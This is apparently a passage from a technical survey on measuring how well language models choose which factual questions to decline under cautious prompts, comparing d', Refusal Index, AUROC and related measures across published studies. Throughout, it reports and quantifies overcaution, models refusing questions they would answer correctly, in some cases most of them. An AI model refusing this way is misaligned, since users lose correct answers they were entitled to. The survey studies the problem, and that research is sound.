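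Meta-d' doesn't work for open-ended questions. A question like "In what year was the treaty signed?" has no pair of alternatives, so there is no d' for the main task. Cacioli used the M-ratio (meta-d' divided by d') for such questions in an earlier version of the same paper, then withdrew it after finding that the numerator and denominator both came from the same table of confidence and correctness. This keeps the ratio near 1, and the small differences between models mostly reflected unequal spread.

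The replacement measures what fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right the confidence score removes. It does not assume normal curves and works for any type of question, but it also needs a graded score. If it were applied to plain refusals, it would rise from 0.09 for A to 0.11 for B.

### Matching coverage

The simplest safeguard is to compare prompts at the same coverage, as with B and C. If the forced answers are also the same, a single count determines the whole table. Every measure in this section must then rank the two prompts in the same order, so the argument over normal curves no longer matters.

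Accuracy and hallucination rate can mislead because both depend on how often a model refuses. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. As a share of all questions, the first has a lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%), and the second has higher accuracy (72% against 4.95%). You can't tell from either measure which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

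At equal coverage, we can also express the difference as right answers lost per refusal, which Moon calls *selection regret*. C lost 28 right answers by refusing and B lost 21, so C lost 7 more over 61 refusals, or about 11 more per 100.

Zhang and colleagues also separate better refusals from better answers. If coverage is k and the model's error rate when it answers everything is e, then

error rate on answered questions = e/k − G − D(1 − k)/k

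Here G is the net number of wrong answers that the new prompt corrected, divided by the number of questions answered, and D is the share of refusals that were justified, meaning that they prevented a wrong answer. For B, e is 0.50, k is 0.39, G is 0 and D is 40/61, which gives an error rate of 0.26. Prompt D in the earlier example declined the same 25 questions as A but turned ten right answers into wrong ones, so its error rate is 0.53 instead of A's 0.40. The share of justified refusals is 80% for both, and the entire difference comes from G, which is −10/75. The formula applies at any coverage, but the share of justified refusals can be compared fairly only when coverage is equal, because it falls as a model declines more.

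Prompts rarely have exactly the same coverage. A developer has several ways to deal with this:

- Adjust the wording or the examples on the tuning questions until coverage is within a point or two.
- If one of the two policies has a graded score, move its cutoff until the coverage matches. Zhang and colleagues do this to compare a trained model, which has one fixed coverage, with a filter that can be set anywhere.
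- Thin out the more lenient prompt's answers at random. Thinning A to 39 answers would leave about 23.4 right.

Random thinning requires no assumptions, but it sets a low standard. B exceeds it easily, and C falls just short, by a margin well within chance on a test of this size. Two good prompts allow a higher standard. Assigning each question to A or B at random can give any coverage between 39% and 75%, with the number of right answers falling proportionally between theirs. A third prompt that answered 57% of the questions would need more than 37 right answers to beat that mixture.

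### Which measure to report

The best choice depends mostly on what the developer has collected.

| Data | Measure of discrimination |
|---|---|
| One reply per question, forced answers, nearly equal coverage | Number of right answers at that coverage |
| The same, with different coverage | d' and RI, with random thinning as a check |
| Three or more prompts on the same questions | d' and RI for each prompt, with a test of their assumptions |
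| Many replies per question, or a graded doubt score | AUROC and the risk–coverage curve |
| A two-choice task with confidence ratings | Meta-d' and the M-ratio |

If one prompt scores worse on both d' and RI, the conclusion that it is worse does not depend on the finer details of either measure. If the two measures rank the prompts differently, or if scores differ by only a few hundredths between prompts with very different coverage, the test can't separate a change in the model's judgment from an error in the measures' assumptions.

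If a prompt causes no false refusals, d' has no finite value because z(0) is minus infinity. Gupta and Tanwisuth use the standard correction from Stanislaw and Todorov, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of questions in each group. The corrected value depends on the size of the test. A model that declines 12 of 50 questions it would have answered wrongly and none of 50 it would have answered correctly gets a d' of 1.64, while the same rates on 500 questions of each kind give 2.39. The developer should apply the correction to every prompt in a comparison, including those without zero counts, and report the raw counts so that others can recalculate.

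A report should give propensity, as coverage, c, or both, alongside whichever measure of discrimination it uses. Coverage is how often users get an answer, while c allows for how many of the questions the model would get wrong. *AgentAbstain* shows why a report needs both discrimination and propensity. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, d' barely changed (1.27 to 1.32) while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, c rose by a similar amount, from 0.13 to 0.47, but d' also rose, from 1.37 to 1.78. Both newer models abstained less. The figures imply that DeepSeek's correct abstentions fell from about 56% to 46% of the tasks that called for them, and its needless abstentions from 13% to 8% of the other tasks, much as a change of cutoff would produce. For GPT, correct abstentions fell only from 71% to 66%, while needless ones fell from 21% to 9%.

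## Whether refusal quality survived in tests on factual questions

Published tests mostly suggest that a cautious prompt changes how often a model declines, but that the model still chooses which questions to decline about as well as before. The most direct evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who ran the same models at several levels of caution. Other tests compared complete prompts with each other or with the model's own confidence, and their main results partly reflect changes in how often the model declined.

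### Four levels of caution

Pan and colleagues ran their four prompts on SimpleQA and reported how much each measure varied for five models. The table gives the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation across the four runs divided by their average. A value of 0 means the measure was the same under every prompt. The last column gives the difference in RI between the runs with the most and the fewest refusals, as a share of the model's average RI.

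| Model | Refusal rate | F-score | RI | Change in RI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-123B | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.04 | +6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.03 | −7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.07 | +14% |
| "Qwen2-35B" | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.09 | −19% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.23 | +42% |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.09 | +7% |

(The label "Qwen2-35B" matches none of the models that the paper lists, and may stand for Qwen3-235B.)

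RI varied less than a quarter as much as the refusal rate and less than half as much as the F-score. But accuracy on answered questions rose by about half its average value from the run with the fewest refusals to the run with the most.

The average change of +7% makes RI look steadier than it was, because gains in some models cancel losses in others. Ignoring the signs, the average change was 18%, though much of that could be chance. The 95% interval for Qwen3-32B's RI of 0.34 runs from 0.28 to 0.40, so sampling error alone could produce a coefficient of variation of up to about 0.09, and the observed value was 0.07. Sampling error could also explain the variation for Mistral-123B and Qwen2.5-72B, whose intervals are narrow enough to make a loss of much more than a fifth unlikely.

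Gemma-3-12B appears to be an exception, but its result provides little evidence of a change. Gemma answered only about 5% of the questions correctly, and RI is hard to estimate with so few right answers. The paper gives Gemma's RI as 0.25 with an interval from −0.07 to 0.19, which doesn't contain the estimate, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. If the width of the interval is about right, chance could account for all of Gemma's variation.

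The stability figures cover only these five models, none of which is a Claude, GPT or Gemini model. Pan and colleagues did run all 16 of their models under the four prompts for their comparison of copulas.

### Does a stable index mean stable judgment?

Pan and colleagues state that their prompts change how often the model refuses without making its refusal decisions worse, and they cite an appendix in support. The appendix contains only their check for answer drift, which found over 90% agreement on questions the model answered under both prompts. This check excludes the questions the model declined, so it cannot show whether the refusals were well chosen. If a prompt made a model decline every question beginning with "Who" and answer the rest as before, the agreement would be perfect, even though the refusals would have nothing to do with what the model knew.

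The argument from RI's stability is partly circular. The paper lists stability under different prompts as one of three properties of a good measure of refusal quality, which assumes that the prompts don't change refusal quality. It then takes RI's stability as a sign that the prompts didn't change refusal quality, which assumes that RI is a good measure.

The stability of RI is still some evidence that cautious prompts didn't damage the models' judgment. If they had, a flaw in RI would have had to mask the damage, by roughly the right amount, in several models at once. RI also isn't stable under all conditions. Across the 16 models, it ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a coefficient of variation of about 0.34, so switching models made nearly four times as much difference as switching prompts. The share of questions a model answered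 correctly accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in RI, so differences in knowledge didn't explain much of the gap between models.

In the same results, however, models that declined more often tended to have a higher RI, with a correlation of about 0.5 across the 16 models. This may be because developers who train their models to decline more also train them to decline better, or because RI depends somewhat on the refusal rate after all. Five models with changes in both directions are not enough to show whether RI has that dependence.

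The best independent support is the 0.85 correlation between RI and the AUROC from repeated sampling, which avoids the circularity. But that correlation is across models, and the claim is about one model under different prompts. A much better test would be to compute the same AUROC under the most lenient and the most cautious prompt, even for two or three models.

Researchers could run an easier check on the existing replies. They could change randomly chosen answers from a lenient prompt to refusals until its refusal rate matches the cautious prompt's, then recalculate RI, which should fall. Doing this to Prompt A from the earlier example, until it declined 61 of the 100 questions, would lower its RI from 0.56 to about 0.24. If the real cautious prompt had a clearly higher RI than this altered version, its extra refusals must have been better chosen than random ones.

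Pan and colleagues also tested how consistently each measure ranked the models across eight settings, which were the four prompts on SimpleQA and four other question sets. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, RI scored 0.47 and the F-score 0.90. They attribute the F-score's consistency to differences in accuracy and refusal rate. After they removed the effects of both, RI scored 0.49 and the F-score 0.39, which supports their explanation. RI's agreement of about 0.5 still means that the model with the best-chosen refusals on one set of questions may not have them on another.

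### Confidence, payoffs and principles in one prompt

The full I-CALM prompt combines the five principles with a request for a confidence score and payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for declining. Zong and colleagues compared it mainly with a plainer prompt that only asked for an answer and a confidence score. They kept just enough of the plainer prompt's most confident answers to match I-CALM's coverage. The table gives the results on PopQA.

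| Model | Coverage of both | Accuracy on answers, I-CALM | Accuracy on answers, confidence cutoff | J, I-CALM | J, confidence cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 64.5% | 67.7% | 0.444 | 0.482 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 0.380 | 0.328 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 48.5% | 42.9% | 0.490 | 0.275 |

The paper's headline result is that I-CALM improved J by 28.7% on average. J fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini but rose by 16% for Gemini and by 78% for Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three models. On the 14,267 questions, Llama gave about 360 more right answers with I-CALM than with the cutoff, Gemini gave about 80 more, and GPT-5 mini gave about 260 fewer. The difference for Gemini is within the margin of error.

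Matching coverage doesn't make the J scores fully comparable, because the two prompts also led to different guesses when the models were forced to answer after saying "I don't know". Counting these guesses, Llama got about 27% of all questions right with I-CALM and 30% with the plainer prompt. Worse guesses make refusals look better justified, which raises J even if users gain nothing. If both policies are scored against the plainer prompt's total of right answers, I-CALM's J is roughly 0.41 for GPT-5 mini, 0.35 for Gemini and 0.39 for Llama. The average gain then shrinks from 28.7% to about 11%, all of it from Gemini and Llama.

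The pattern was similar on the 1,000 much harder questions of SimpleQA-Verified. At equal coverage, I-CALM gave about 95 right answers with GPT-5 mini, and the cutoff gave 113. The counts were 249 and 244 with Gemini, and 44 and 32 with Llama.

So I-CALM's refusals were sometimes better chosen than those from a simple confidence cutoff and sometimes worse. If a model already gives informative confidence scores, as GPT-5 mini apparently does, the elaborate prompt may not be worth using.

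### How much of the gain is better judgment?

Zong and colleagues found that removing any one of the three elements of I-CALM lowered J, and they conclude that all three help the model decline the questions it would get wrong. But J also changes when only the cutoff moves. The next table compares these ablations with two other prompts that allowed GPT-5 mini to decline PopQA questions. The fourth column shows the J that a model with a constant d' of 1.15 would get at the same coverage if 55% of its forced answers were wrong, as they were under I-CALM.

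| Prompt | Coverage | J | J expected if d' stayed at 1.15 | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and payoffs, no reward for declining | 85% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.1 |
| I-CALM without payoffs | 76% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 1.3 |
| I-CALM without principles | 69% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 0.44 | 0.42 | 1.2 |
| Plain permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 0.34 | 0.37 | 1.1 |
| I-CALM without the confidence request | 25% | 0.30 | 0.34 | 1.0 |

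A model whose judgment never changed would reproduce the J scores to within 0.04. J is highest for the full I-CALM prompt mostly because that prompt puts the cutoff near the middle, where J peaks. J rises by 0.23 from the first row to the fourth, and the shift in cutoff alone would account for about 0.2 of that.

The confidence request is the only element whose removal may have harmed GPT-5 mini's judgment. Without it, J fell from 0.44 to 0.30 and d' from 1.2 to 1.0. Harm is plausible because having to state a number might make a model consider its answer before deciding. But the cutoff also moved a long way, and unequal spread of the size Cacioli found could just about produce the same fall in d'. Removing the payoffs or the principles did not change d'.

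GPT-5 mini may not be typical, though. The table below compares I-CALM with and without the five principles for all five models that Zong and colleagues tested on PopQA.

| Model | Coverage, without / with | J, without / with | d', without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 69% / 56% | 0.38 / 0.44 | 1.23 / 1.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% / 53% | 0.42 / 0.48 | 1.29 / 1.35 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 84% / 71% | 0.22 / 0.38 | 1.00 / 1.17 |
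| Qwen3-4B | 57% / 50% | 0.22 / 0.29 | 0.60 / 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 78% / 45% | 0.24 / 0.49 | 1.05 / 1.34 |

J rose for every model. For the two OpenAI models, d' hardly changed, so the rise in J came almost entirely from declining more often. For the other three, d' rose by 0.15 to 0.29. With 14,267 questions, those increases are too large to be due to chance, and unequal spread of the size just mentioned would explain less than half of each.

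Another reason to doubt Llama's rise in d' is that its forced answers were slightly less accurate with the principles. Holding their accuracy constant would lower its d' from 1.34 to about 1.12. Gemini's and Qwen's forced answers were about as accurate either way, so their results are better evidence that a change of wording can slightly improve a model's judgment rather than only preserve it.

J was highest with the principles in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA-Verified. There, the principles led the model to decline more of the questions it would have got wrong (45%, up from 35%), but false refusals, where it declined questions it would have got right, rose from 17% to 33%. It would have got only about 90 questions right, so how much the principles hurt in this case is uncertain.

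J is also unreliable for comparing refusal quality across question sets. With payoffs but no principles, GPT-5 mini had a d' of about 1.2 on both TriviaQA and PopQA, but its J was 0.14 on TriviaQA, the easier set, and 0.38 on PopQA. J was lower on TriviaQA because the model declined far fewer questions there, not because its judgment was worse.

The kind of question can matter more than the prompt. Zong and colleagues split PopQA questions by page views for the answer's Wikipedia article. Under the full I-CALM prompt, GPT-4o mini had a d' of about 1.1 on the most popular third and 1.6 on the least popular third. That difference is larger than any produced by changing the prompt in the table above.

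### Rewards for declining and penalties for errors

The payoff tests confirm that GPT-5 mini's cutoff for answering moved without following the threshold implied by the payoffs. With the standard payoffs and no principles, the model should answer when it is more than 70% sure, and it answered 69% of the PopQA questions. When Zong and colleagues multiplied the penalty for an error by 100, which raises the threshold to over 99%, the model still answered 69%.

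Multiplying the reward for declining by 100 had a much larger effect, cutting coverage to about 43%. Declining then earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, so the best policy was to decline everything. The model fell well short of that.

Moderate changes to the size of the reward had little effect on coverage. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 points moves the threshold from 60% to 90%, but coverage fell only from 69% to 65%. Introducing the reward had already lowered coverage from 85% to 69%, so the model seems to have responded mostly to being told that declining would earn points.

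In these tests d' stayed between about 1.1 and 1.3, even when the payoffs were absurd. For this model, then, changing the payoffs is a fairly safe way to change the refusal rate, though a developer can't predict how much a given payoff will change it.

### Refusals against the model's own ratings

A model's refusals can stay as well chosen when the prompt changes and still be worse than the model could manage. If a model correctly rates an answer as probably right when asked, but declines to give that answer, its refusals aren't using all the information it has. Moon tests for this by comparing refusals with the models' own ratings at matched coverage.

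The average loss was 6.8 right answers per 100 refusals (interval 1.2 to 12.2), but results varied widely among the 12 small open checkpoints. One checkpoint lost 29 fewer right answers per 100 refusals than it would have using its ratings, and another lost 19 more.

The result also depends on which rating is used as the standard. Moon separately asked the models, before they answered, whether they knew the answer. Measured against that rating, the models' own refusals did slightly better on average, losing 5.9 fewer right answers per 100, though the interval just includes zero. Under two other ways of handling answer drift, the models' own refusals instead lost more right answers, by 7.9 and 2.1 per 100.

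The method of counting refusals mattered even more. When a script that looked for declared refusals replaced the grading model, only four checkpoints had enough refusals and answers to compare. Their average loss against the first rating rose from 9.7 to 29.6 per 100 refusals. Moon treats the comparison as a warning about measurement rather than as a finding about how models decide. That seems right, since reasonable choices of method could support very different conclusions.

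A second comparison gave a more consistent result. The line telling models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" made them decline over 90% of questions. They mostly knew the answers to the few they still attempted, getting about 85% of those right when forced to answer, compared with 47% of all questions. Selecting the same number of questions by the models' own ratings would have raised the 85% by only 2 to 4 percentage points, and every interval for that gain included zero. At the 75% threshold, two Tulu 3 checkpoints chose questions clearly better than selection by their ratings would have.

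These figures rest on about 40 answered questions per checkpoint, so they can't rule out a moderate difference. But they show that a crude instruction can make small models extremely reluctant to answer without making it random which questions they answer. The models did refuse too often, withholding roughly five-sixths of the answers they would have got right.

### When the model has documents to read

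The evidence is less encouraging when models answer from supplied documents, as they do in many products. Pan and colleagues measured RI for five models on questions about Wikipedia facts that the models had to recall from training, and on three sets of questions with supplied documents.

| Model | Recall, no document | Document supports a false claim | Document lacks the answer | Documents conflict |
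|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

RI fell to half its level on recall questions when documents contradicted each other, and to two-thirds of that level when the answer was missing from the document. Only Mistral-Large did as well with the answer missing as it did on recall. Pan and colleagues suggest that models need at least partial information, from training or the document, to judge when to decline.

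The test's design allows a simpler explanation. Questions in the last two columns have no right answer to compare with, so the researchers mixed them half and half with the recall questions before calculating RI. A low RI on this mixture could mean that the model chose badly which questions to refuse within each half, or that having a document made it readier to answer.

Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 recall questions wrong, and it declines 30 of those and 10 of the other 50. Its d' is 1.1. If we add 100 questions whose documents lack the answer, and the model declines 30 of them, it has declined only 60 of the 150 questions it would get wrong. Its d' on the combined set is 0.6, even though its decisions on the recall questions haven't changed.

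The two explanations call for different remedies. If documents make a model too ready to answer, a stricter instruction for questions with documents might recover much of the loss. If the model can't tell when a document lacks the answer, a stricter instruction will also make it withhold many good answers. A developer can find out which explanation applies by separately reporting how often the model declines when the document lacks the answer and how often it declines when the document contains it.

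The document tests also did not compare different levels of caution. They show that a model that refuses well on trivia may not refuse well with documents, but they don't show whether a cautious prompt would make its refusals with documents better or worse.

### Which models these tests cover

Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025. Pan and colleagues tested models as new as Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.5, but their stability figures come from older or smaller open models. Moon tested open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

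Zong and colleagues tested one model that clearly dates from 2026, the small, inexpensive Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Their appendix also gives GPT-5.5's identifier for the model they call GPT-5 mini. This is probably a mistake, because the model answered only 13% of SimpleQA-Verified correctly, far below even the full GPT-5's score on the original SimpleQA. None of the three papers ran these comparisons on a flagship model from 2026, so a developer using one would need to test whether refusal quality stays stable on it.

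## How an instruction to be cautious acts inside the model

In most tests so far, a cautious prompt changed how many questions a model declined much more than how well it chose which ones to decline. The *two-stage account* of abstention offers an explanation. In this account, the model first forms an internal signal of how likely its answer is to be right, then declines if the signal is below a threshold. An instruction to be cautious raises the threshold without changing the signal.

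Kumaran and colleagues, who set out to test this account, write the second stage as

probability of declining = σ((T − C)/τ)

Here C is the model's confidence, T is the threshold, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The model is equally likely to decline or answer when C equals T. The *policy temperature*, τ, sets how gradually the model goes from answering to declining as confidence falls. With T at 50% and τ at 20 points, the model would decline 12% of the time when it is 90% confident and 38% of the time when it is 60% confident. Raising T to 77% increases these chances to 34% and 70%.

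The model becomes more likely to decline both questions, but it is still more likely to decline the one it is less sure of. So the account predicts that a new prompt changes the number of refusals but not how the questions rank by their likelihood of being declined. The Refusal Index, as Pan and colleagues define it, depends only on how the questions rank, so it should stay exactly the same. The prediction fails if the instruction also changes C more for some questions than for others.

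### Measuring confidence before the model can decline

In the first of the experiment's four phases, four models answered 1,000 four-option questions with no option to decline. The measure of confidence was the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer, adjusted to better match the model's actual accuracy. Since the prompt didn't mention declining, this measure can't simply reflect a decision to decline.

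The second phase added the option to decline and the "better to be safe than sorry" prompt. Kumaran and colleagues used the confidence they had measured in the first phase to predict whether the model would decline each question. For GPT-4o, 10 more points of confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points, and the model was equally likely to decline or answer at 77% confidence. On a common scale, confidence had an effect of 0.99, while the difficulty of the question, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text and the strongest feature of the question's wording each had an effect of about 0.1.

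Confidence was therefore the best predictor tested, but it left most of the variation in refusals unexplained. Confidence alone scored 0.11 on a measure of fit where 0 means no better than guessing from the overall refusal rate and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o always gave its most probable reply, so the gradual slope of its curve must come from differences between questions that the confidence measure missed, rather than from random sampling.

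The published counts also let us compare the models' refusals with their confidence. In the table, d' for refusals comes from the drops in the numbers of right and wrong answers between the two phases. We calculate d' for confidence from its AUROC, assuming normal distributions with equal spread.

| Model | Right when forced | Declined | d' of refusals | d' of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 0.26 | 0.94 |
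| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four models declined more often when they were less confident, but they still chose their refusals poorly. A simple cutoff on their own answer probabilities would have done much better. These estimates are rough because some answers changed between the phases. GPT-4o's original choice was still its preferred answer in only 82% of cases. The prompt's false warning about unanswerable questions may also have caused some of the refusals.

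### Steering the signal

A correlation between confidence and refusals doesn't show that one causes the other, so the third phase used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. This requires access to the activations, which is available for Gemma 3 27B but not for GPT-4o.

Kumaran and colleagues took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred answering to declining and 25 on which it preferred answering only weakly. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups did not differ in accuracy. The researchers subtracted the weak group's average activations from the strong group's to get a "high-confidence" pattern, and reversed its sign to get a "low-confidence" one. They then added one of these patterns at a single layer while Gemma responded to 500 new questions.

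Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions. On average across the middle layers where steering worked best, the strongest low-confidence steering raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest high-confidence steering lowered it to 7.0%. The extra refusals were only slightly better chosen than random ones. As the share of questions answered fell from 93% to 33.5%, accuracy on those questions rose from 53.7% to 59.2%.

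The researchers also ran a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through an intermediate quantity. They attributed 67% of steering's effect to a shift of probability from the declining option to the best real answer, and 26% to a change in the curve linking confidence to refusals. They concluded that steering worked mainly through the first stage, by changing confidence, and had little effect on the threshold.

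The steering result is good evidence that this pattern of activations influences refusals, but weaker evidence that the pattern represents confidence. The researchers derived the pattern by comparing questions on which Gemma was close to declining with questions on which it was not, so it may partly represent declining itself. The mediation analysis has a similar problem. Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it declined exactly when declining was more probable than the best real answer. A change in the gap between those two probabilities will therefore account for most of a change in refusals, almost regardless of what changed the gap.

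Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, avoided part of this problem in a follow-up with Gemma 4 31B. The steering pattern came from Gemma's activations after it had answered but before any prompt had mentioned declining, and it was specific to the confidence the model reported. Adding this pattern still changed how often the model later declined.

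### Stating the threshold in the prompt

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues tried to influence the second stage directly. The prompt told the models to rate their confidence silently, answer if it was above a threshold T, and otherwise decline. T varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. For GPT-4o, the stated threshold and the confidence measured in the first phase had effects of about equal size on refusals, at 1.03 and 1.09 on the common scale.

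A model that followed the instruction would switch from answering to declining when T rose above its confidence. The table shows the value of T at which each model switched when it was 80% confident, according to the curves Kumaran and colleagues fitted. The next column shows how much that value changed for each extra percentage point of confidence.

| Model | Switching point at 80% confidence | Movement per point of confidence | Policy temperature, in points |
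|---|---|---|---|
| Following the rule exactly | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% | 1.05 | 39 |
| Qwen 80B | 67% | 1.49 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 0.66 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 1.80 | 31 |

(Gemma's row comes from the best of the 20 paraphrases, since it hardly responded to the original prompt.)

All four models were too cautious at this level of confidence, GPT-4o most of all. Judging by its curve, GPT-4o was equally likely to decline or answer a question at 60% confidence when the prompt told it to decline only below 10%. This is consistent with its declining 47% of questions at that threshold. It had no good reason to decline any of them, because even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, which is above the 10% threshold.

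DeepSeek's switching point was nearly correct, but its policy temperature was the highest. When it was 80% confident, its chance of declining rose only from about 34% at T = 50% to 65% at T = 100%. A developer who measured only DeepSeek's average threshold would miss how loosely its individual decisions followed that threshold.

Kumaran and colleagues take the fourth phase as evidence that the instruction acts mostly on the threshold, because confidence from the first phase kept predicting refusals when the prompt stated a threshold. This is reasonable support, but their equation gives confidence the same weight at every threshold, which assumes that a strict instruction doesn't change the order of refusals. Letting the weight vary with the threshold would test this. The researchers also say they can't exclude some effect of the instruction on confidence.

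### What the signal tracks

The gap between the models' refusals and their answer probabilities raises the question of what the first-stage signal contains. In Kumaran's follow-up, eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model then received its answer in a new prompt and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

The confidence ratings predicted this later decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The difference in AUROC averaged 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers showed no such difference on average. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, Kumaran also removed the part of the class-based ratings that the answer probabilities explained. The remainder still predicted refusals (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted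 correctness no better than chance (0.49).

The same pattern appeared inside Gemma 4 31B. Kumaran trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, at the point just after the answer. One probe predicted the later decision to decline with an AUROC of about 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only about 0.66.

This supports the first half of the two-stage account, because even before any prompt mentioned withholding answers, the activations largely indicated which ones the model would withhold. But the signal seems closer to a willingness to stand by an answer than to an estimate of whether the answer is right. If so, a cautious prompt can leave discrimination intact because it only moves a threshold along a signal that was never very informative about correctness, and moving the threshold in either direction would not make the signal more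 informative.

The follow-up also compared the prompt with and without a cautionary clause. The models declined less often without the clause, but they still declined wrong answers more often than right ones across the combinations tested. This is consistent with a change of threshold, but it is weak evidence for one, because the models could have become much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and still shown the same pattern.

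A system prompt also has more opportunity to interfere than the prompts in the follow-up did. A language model's internal state at each position in the text can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones, so an instruction that comes after the answer can't change how the model reached it. A system prompt comes before the question, so it can affect how the model reads the question, which answer it chooses and how confident it becomes.

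### How cleanly the two stages separate

The base-rate experiment in *Represented but misread* is a stricter test of whether an instruction can move only the threshold. Changing the stated share of AI-written texts moved the threshold (the criterion) by 1.19 on average, but it also moved sensitivity (d') by 0.14.

For each text, the experimenters measured how much the model favored the answer "AI" over "human" by subtracting the log probability of "human" from that of "AI". When the stated odds of an AI text rose from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, an ideal judge would raise this difference by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. Base models, which had no training as assistants, shifted by less than that, while most assistant-trained models shifted by more. As with the stated thresholds, models generally responded in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

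The sentence about the share of AI texts must have changed the order of some texts, because d' changed by 0.14. The paper calculates d' from the area under the curve, which depends only on that order, so adding the same amount to every text's score would have left d' unchanged. Unequal spread can't explain the change, as it might if d' had been calculated from a single pair of rates. Random sampling can't explain it either, because the experimenters read the probabilities directly.

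The change in d' was small compared with the shift in the criterion, but not negligible. For comparison, training the base models to be assistants lowered d' by 0.34 on average. Some of the test sets were also small (one had only 103 texts, from 14 newspaper articles), so the changes might not recur with other texts. Deciding who wrote a text is also a different task from deciding whether to answer a question. Still, the experiment shows that one sentence in a prompt can move a threshold while also slightly changing how the model ranks the texts, so it is reasonable to expect instructions about refusing to have similar effects.

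Another result from the same paper suggests that discrimination could change without any change in what the model represents. Linear probes separated true negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", from false ones at or near the best possible score in every model. Yet several base models answered poorly when asked whether such statements were true, until further training fixed their answers. A model can thus hold useful information that its answers don't use. Whether a system prompt, like training, can get a model to use that information is an open question.

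### How an instruction could harm the choice of refusals

An instruction might make a model decline questions because of their surface features. For example, a warning about outdated information could lead it to decline any question that contains a year, even when it knows the answer. Such refusals would replace better-chosen ones, so discrimination would fall.

Some evidence suggests that refusals depend on features of the question as well as on confidence. For Gemma 3 27B in the second phase, difficulty, the availability of relevant text and features of the wording together predicted refusals with a fit of 0.084, and adding confidence raised the fit only to 0.143. Kumaran and colleagues could also have missed some cues, because their ten measures of wording captured only 23% of the variation between questions. However, these results come from a single prompt, so it is conjecture that a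 more cautious instruction would strengthen the influence of surface features. A developer could test this by predicting refusals from question wording under a lenient prompt and a cautious one, then comparing the fits.

An instruction could also change how a model reasons before it answers. A model told to be careful might list reasons for doubt on every question, which could lower its confidence in answers it knows as much as in guesses. This too is conjecture. The four-phase experiment can't settle it, because GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen were limited to three tokens (short pieces of text), too few to write out any reasoning. The follow-up included reasoning models, but they finished reasoning before any mention of declining.

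Two earlier results are compatible with this kind of harm. Phi-4's answers became less accurate when it had to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", and GPT-5 mini's d' was lower when the prompt did not ask for its confidence. Neither test recorded whether the reasoning changed. A more direct test would give the instruction before the reasoning in one run and after it in another, then compare the refusals.

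A very strict instruction can push nearly every question past the threshold, as researchers have repeatedly observed, most dramatically in Llama-3-8B. Under the two-stage account, the questions would keep their order, and the model would still answer the few it had the most confidence in. Moon's checkpoints roughly fit this description, since they mostly knew the answers to the few questions they still attempted. DeepSeek declined 82% of the questions in the second phase, yet its refusals had the second-highest d' of the four models, after Qwen's.

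Extreme caution therefore clearly reduces coverage, but there is little evidence that it also harms discrimination. It could do so if a model's confidence ratings cluster at one end of the scale. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on difficult academic questions, it gave 100 more than 98% of the time, although it got most of the answers wrong. If the model's decisions relied on a signal like that, no threshold could separate its good answers from its bad ones, and a prompt strict enough to produce many refusals would make the model refuse almost at random.

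## Refusing harmful requests and unwarranted actions

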